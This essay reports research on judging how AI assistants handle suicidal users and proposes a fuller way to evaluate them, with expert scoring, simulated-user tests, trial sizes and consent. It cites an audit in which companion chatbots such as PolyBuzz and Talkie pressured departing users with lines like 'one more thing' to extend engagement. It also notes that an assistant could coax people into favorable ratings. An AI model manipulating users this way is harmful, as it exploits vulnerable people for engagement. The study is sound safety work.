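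PolyBuzz applied pressure in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten goodbye. They randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

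| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

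The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times matches the increase in messages. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold at most, or 82 more seconds per person. If a company used the "one more thing" reply for a million goodbyes a day and the effect held, its users would spend about 22,700 more hours a day chatting.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the pressuring replies, but enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a pressuring reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

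Complaints and cancellations may not expose all such tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Pleading and grabbing made people more inclined to quit, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, made them no more inclined to quit or to criticise the app to others.

The participants were paid volunteers, not people in crisis, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The audit also didn't cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is strong evidence that a single sentence can raise engagement without making the conversation more enjoyable.

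### Distress before and after

The simplest alternative is to ask people to rate their distress from 0 to 10 near the start of the conversation and again at the end. The question should appear on a separate screen, because an assistant that asks for the ratings itself could learn to coax people into giving favorable ones.

The question also has to be about how the person feels right now. *Co-creating a program theory and evaluability assessment* (Tibbs, Dwan-O'Reilly and colleagues, 2026) examined how to evaluate Jigsaw Live Chat, an Irish text service for young people. They note that many evaluations of such services use symptom scales designed to track fairly stable traits over several weeks, and a single chat is unlikely to change those traits. Jigsaw measures distress only before the chat and satisfaction only afterwards, so it can't calculate a change in either.

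Measuring satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring distress. Tibbs and colleagues cite a study in which most young people didn't feel more hopeful, less depressed or less overwhelmed after a chat, but still found it helpful.

Before-and-after ratings are weak mainly because people who leave early rarely give the second rating, and reweighting the answers removes only part of the bias. Some people may also feel worse after saying aloud what is wrong, even if saying it makes them safer, and a rating at the end of the conversation would count that as a failure.

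### How the conversation ended

Coders can read the last part of each conversation and record how it ended. For an assistant, useful categories would be an ending both sides acknowledged, a goodbye the assistant accepted, a goodbye it delayed, an interruption the person mentioned, the person no longer replying, and the assistant ending the conversation.

Most conversations will probably end without a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched real chats for 60 common farewell expressions and found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those on Flourish. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so a company that treated a high share of goodbyes as success would still be partly measuring length.

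Searching conversations for words like "goodbye" is risky because a suicidal person may mean it as a warning rather than a farewell to the assistant, so someone has to read it in context.

The most useful figure is the share of goodbyes that the assistant tried to delay. Developers can calculate it without guessing why anyone went silent, and they can act on it directly. But it doesn't measure whether the person was better off when they left.

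### Blind scoring by experts

Experts can judge the assistant's part in the conversation without relying on users to answer a survey. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have already developed a form for rating live crisis calls, to evaluate centres in California. They describe it in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*.

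The rater first records what the call was about and whether current suicidal thoughts, past thoughts or past attempts came up, noting whether the counsellor asked or the caller volunteered the information. If someone was in immediate danger, the rater records what the counsellor did and whether the caller agreed to a plan. The rater then scores the counsellor's behaviour, the caller's distress at the start and end, and the quality of the rapport, problem-solving and referrals. The rater can also mark that a call ended because someone walked in or the battery died.

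Two raters scored the same 18 calls to test the form. The table gives their agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between calls. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The last column gives a possible way to adapt each item for an assistant.

| Item | Agreement | Possible version for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
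| Distress at the start | 0.92 | Keep, using the first messages about the problem |
| Referrals | 0.89 | Did the assistant check that the suggested help suited the person? |
| Distress at the end | 0.79 | Keep, with a "can't tell" option for people who went silent |
| Rapport | 0.49 | Did the replies address specific things the person said? |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 0.46 | Did the person choose or change any part of the plan? |
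| Let the caller talk about feelings | 0.00 | Did the assistant cut off or ignore a feeling the person expressed? |

The zero may only mean that nearly every counsellor let callers talk, which would leave almost no differences for the raters to agree about. The low figures for rapport and problem-solving are more worrying, because those qualities went with better endings on crisis lines. Jaycox and colleagues used these results to revise the form, so the final version may be more reliable. An adapted form would need its own test, with far more than 18 conversations.

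Raters shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote the replies, how long the person kept using it or what they said in any later survey. Hiding the version labels helps even if the versions behave differently enough for raters to tell them apart, though the blinding won't be perfect in that case.

A company also shouldn't compare its scores with a rival's without checking who uses each product. Ramchand and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, reported on live monitoring of 241 calls at ten Californian centres. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one centre to 57% at another, and the first centre has a much easier job.

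Expert scoring has limits too. The RAND raters didn't listen to calls from people who refused consent, were under 18, or were too intoxicated or unwell to consent, so some of the hardest calls were missing. Experts can also give a high score to a reply that didn't help the person who received it.

### Whether the person reached someone

Developers can use a follow-up survey to ask whether the person went on to talk to a friend, relative, crisis counsellor or health professional. This is closer to what developers want to know than whether the person clicked a hotline link.

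*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The 1,222 participants were visitors to a Dutch helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little interest in making contact. They were randomly shown either standard advice or a message that addressed their particular doubt. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the others followed the link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be chance. But the tailored group said they were more likely to make contact later, scoring 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55 for the others.

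The messages worked when measured by people's intentions but not by their clicks. The service is anonymous, so nobody could find out how many people in either group ever spoke to a counsellor.

The trial that found a 23% rise in the use of crisis services asked people afterwards whether they had tried any. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, studied Koko, an app on which users help one another with stressful situations. Everyone whose post suggested a crisis saw a list of services, and half were randomly assigned to a version that also responded to their doubts about using one. Hours later, the app asked, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?"

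Only 41.3% answered the follow-up question, and those who didn't were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6%, compared with 45.8%). The question was also vague. Of the people who answered it after telling the app they weren't in crisis, 41% said they had used a crisis service. The researchers suspect that some had been in crisis after all, but others may have counted opening a web page as using a service. A better question would be, "Since that conversation, have you talked to another person about how you were feeling?"

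For comparison, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* summarises a study in which 44% of Lifeline callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care. A higher figure isn't always better, because an assistant could raise it by pestering people who only needed to talk, and a person may reach a counsellor who makes things worse. The survey should also ask whether the contact helped and whether the person felt pushed into it.

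### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users are useful for testing as well as training because they can reveal dangerous behaviour before release. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of the same name from the mental health company Spring Health. One model plays a user in conversation with the assistant, based on a profile developed under clinicians' guidance. A second model judges the conversation using a clinical scoring guide, and the test uses the results to rate the assistant.

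The judge considers whether the assistant noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the person to human help, stayed supportive and kept within its limits as an AI. A single serious fault in any area gives that area the worst rating, "high potential for harm".

At first, the judging model matched clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the area (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a later version on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

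Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 17% of ratings, compared with about 72% if they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random. Their agreement score was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judging model scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view.

Those are good results, but the judge was weaker at catching the most dangerous replies. It caught 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated high in potential for harm, depending on the model used as judge. Agreement may also depend on the chatbot. It was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with the newer Gemini 3, although each figure comes from only 30 conversations. Developers should check the judge against clinicians again whenever assistants change significantly.

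The simulated users are the bigger problem. They were instructed to disclose suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, about what you'd expect from guessing among three levels. Guarded people are the hardest to help, and the test can't yet simulate them reliably. The simulated users also tended to repeat themselves.

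The conversations in the study stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words and always ended with a reply from the chatbot, so they can't show what happens after hours of talk or when someone leaves without warning. Tests with simulated users are still worth running because they can expose faults, such as the referral failures Nix reported, without putting anyone at risk. A good score is a reason to move on to more careful testing with real people.

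### A fair comparison of two policies

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two acceptable versions of an assistant, just as they could assign crisis line callers to one of two acceptable kinds of help. The table shows one possible comparison.

| After signs of suicidal thoughts | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to what the person said and asks directly about suicide | Yes | Yes |
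| Gives local crisis contacts and keeps talking | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what makes it hard to contact someone, and works through it | Only if the person raises it | Yes |
| Follows the emergency procedure if the danger is immediate | Yes | Yes |

Nobody knows which would do better, since the Koko, Dutch and ResourceBot studies tested similar steps with mixed results.

The same software would look for signs of suicidal thoughts in both groups, and the versions would differ only after it found some. Otherwise, one version might draw out more disclosures and end up with a different mix of people. The researchers would keep each person on the same version in every chat and count them once.

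Evaluators would also need to check that the assistant followed its policy. Tibbs and colleagues cite a study of a helpline chat service in which only 52.9% of chats followed the planned framework. The analysis should keep people in their assigned group even if the assistant departed from its policy, because dropping them could make the groups less comparable.

The main outcome would be whether the person had talked to someone about how they felt within a week. Suppose 20% do so with version A, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 25% with version B. That is close to the relative increase that Koko found. The number of answers needed in each group is:

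n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers per group. If only 29% of people answer the follow-up, each group needs about 3,760 people. The Koko trial had about 326 answers per group, which would have been enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 29%, but not to 25%.

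A large company could find that many people quickly. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated, and one in 20 of them has agreed to take part, an assistant with 100 million weekly users would have about 7,500 participants in a week. A small company might need to work with others.

### When the people who answer differ

A large sample doesn't solve the problem of missing answers. In this invented example, 20% of the people in each group actually talked to someone, so the two versions are equally good.

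| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 3,760 | 3,760 |
| Actually talked to someone | 752 (20%) | 752 (20%) |
| Response rate among those who did | 29% | 37% |
| Response rate among those who didn't | 29% | 27% |
| Answers received | about 1,090 | about 1,090 |
| Apparent share who talked to someone | 20% | 25.5% |

Version B may have talked so much about contacting people that those who hadn't done so were embarrassed to reply. That could explain why it seems to have produced the improvement the trial was looking for. The response rate is 29% in both groups, so comparing response rates wouldn't reveal the problem.

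Researchers could partly correct for missing answers by picking a few hundred people at random from those who didn't answer and trying much harder to reach them, using a method those people had agreed to beforehand. The researchers could then estimate how the majority who didn't answer differed from those who did in each group. Expert scores and ending codes would also help.

### Why not count deaths?

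Preventing deaths is the most important aim, but deaths are too rare to be the trial's main outcome. Van der Burgt and colleagues cite an estimate of 703,000 suicides worldwide in 2019, or about 9 per 100,000 people. The rate among people who tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts is surely much higher. But even if 1 in 1,000 died during the follow-up period, we would expect only about four deaths in each group, and a difference between three and five could easily be due to chance.

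By the same formula, a study would need about 353,000 people per group to detect a one-fifth fall in deaths, from 10 per 10,000 people to 8. Researchers would also have to learn of every death, which would mean linking private chats to names and death records. Many users would reasonably refuse that.

A trial judged only by deaths could also miss benefits. Jaycox and colleagues summarise a controlled study from 1976 in which a crisis centre rang one group of people every week for an average of 18 months. The number of suicides didn't differ between the groups, but the people who got the calls were less depressed and made better use of professional help. Researchers should still investigate each death they learn of, without waiting for the statistics.

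### Consent, privacy and when to stop

The two earlier trials handled consent differently. Koko relied on terms and conditions that allowed it to share users' posts for research, and it routinely assigned people to different versions of the app. The Dutch researchers asked each person for explicit consent and kept no IP addresses. Explicit consent is better for an assistant, and the company should ask for it before any crisis. People who agree in advance may not be typical users, but the comparison between the two groups would still be fair.

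Permission to send a survey shouldn't count as permission to let experts read the chats. The follow-up message also has to be discreet, since a notification that mentions suicide could reveal to anyone who sees the phone that the conversation took place. A message such as "How have things been since we last checked in?" is enough.

Anyone who reads the conversations needs a way to act on what they find. RAND's monitors could alert the centre if a caller was still in immediate danger when the call ended. An expert who reads a transcript a month later is too late to do that, so the assistant's ordinary emergency procedure has to work without the research team. The experts should review a sample of conversations within a day or two to check that the procedure works.

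An independent board, with clinicians, a statistician and people who have been through a suicidal crisis, should be able to stop the trial. Its stopping rules must be set before the trial starts, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first "significant" difference raises the risk of a false positive, to about 14% with five checks at the usual 5% level. One standard solution is to check once, halfway through, and stop early for benefit only if the p-value is below about 0.005.

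The threshold for harm should be lower, because continuing with a dangerous version is worse than abandoning a good one. For example, the board might pause the trial if experts found serious safety failures in 14 of 400 conversations with one version and 4 of 400 with the other. If an assistant encouraged one person to die, the company should fix the fault immediately, whatever the totals were.

### A scorecard, and who keeps it

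Between trials, a company could review the following measures after each update.

| Measure | Who records it | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety failures | Simulated-user tests before release, blind experts afterwards | Any rise blocks or reverses the update |
| Talked to another person, and found it helpful | The user, a week later | Main outcome |
| Change in distress | The user, on a separate screen | Should improve, with the response rate alongside |
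| Quality of the replies | Blind experts, on the adapted RAND form | Should improve |
| Goodbyes that the assistant delayed | Coders | As close to zero as possible |
| Conversations that the assistant ended too soon | Coders | As close to zero as possible |
| Conversation length | Automatic log | Warning sign only |
| Return visits | Automatic log | Warning sign only |

The company shouldn't combine these into a single score, because that score could hide a serious failure. It should set no target for conversation length or return visits, and neither a rise nor a fall in them should count in an update's favour. If the median conversation grew from 12 minutes to 18 after an update, for example, reviewers would read a random sample of conversations from before and after. If people were explaining more of what was wrong, nothing would need to change, but if the assistant had started saying "one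 more thing", the company should withdraw the update.

An outside body with ethical oversight, such as a university or a public health agency, should hold the research data. Companies have too much at stake to be the only judges of their own products, and even careful studies often have close ties to the companies involved. Spring Health employed the clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations, and one of the three researchers in the Koko trial had co-founded Koko. The results may still be right, but these ties are a good reason to let outsiders repeat the analysis.

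The outside body would keep the group assignments, survey answers and expert scores, along with transcripts from people who agreed to share them. It would remove names before experts read anything, delete the link to users' accounts on a fixed date and give the company only totals. Keeping a second copy of these private conversations is a risk, so the body should collect transcripts only for the sample that experts will read. Its contract should bar the company from using the data for advertising or training, and should let the researchers publish the results even if the company doesn't like them.
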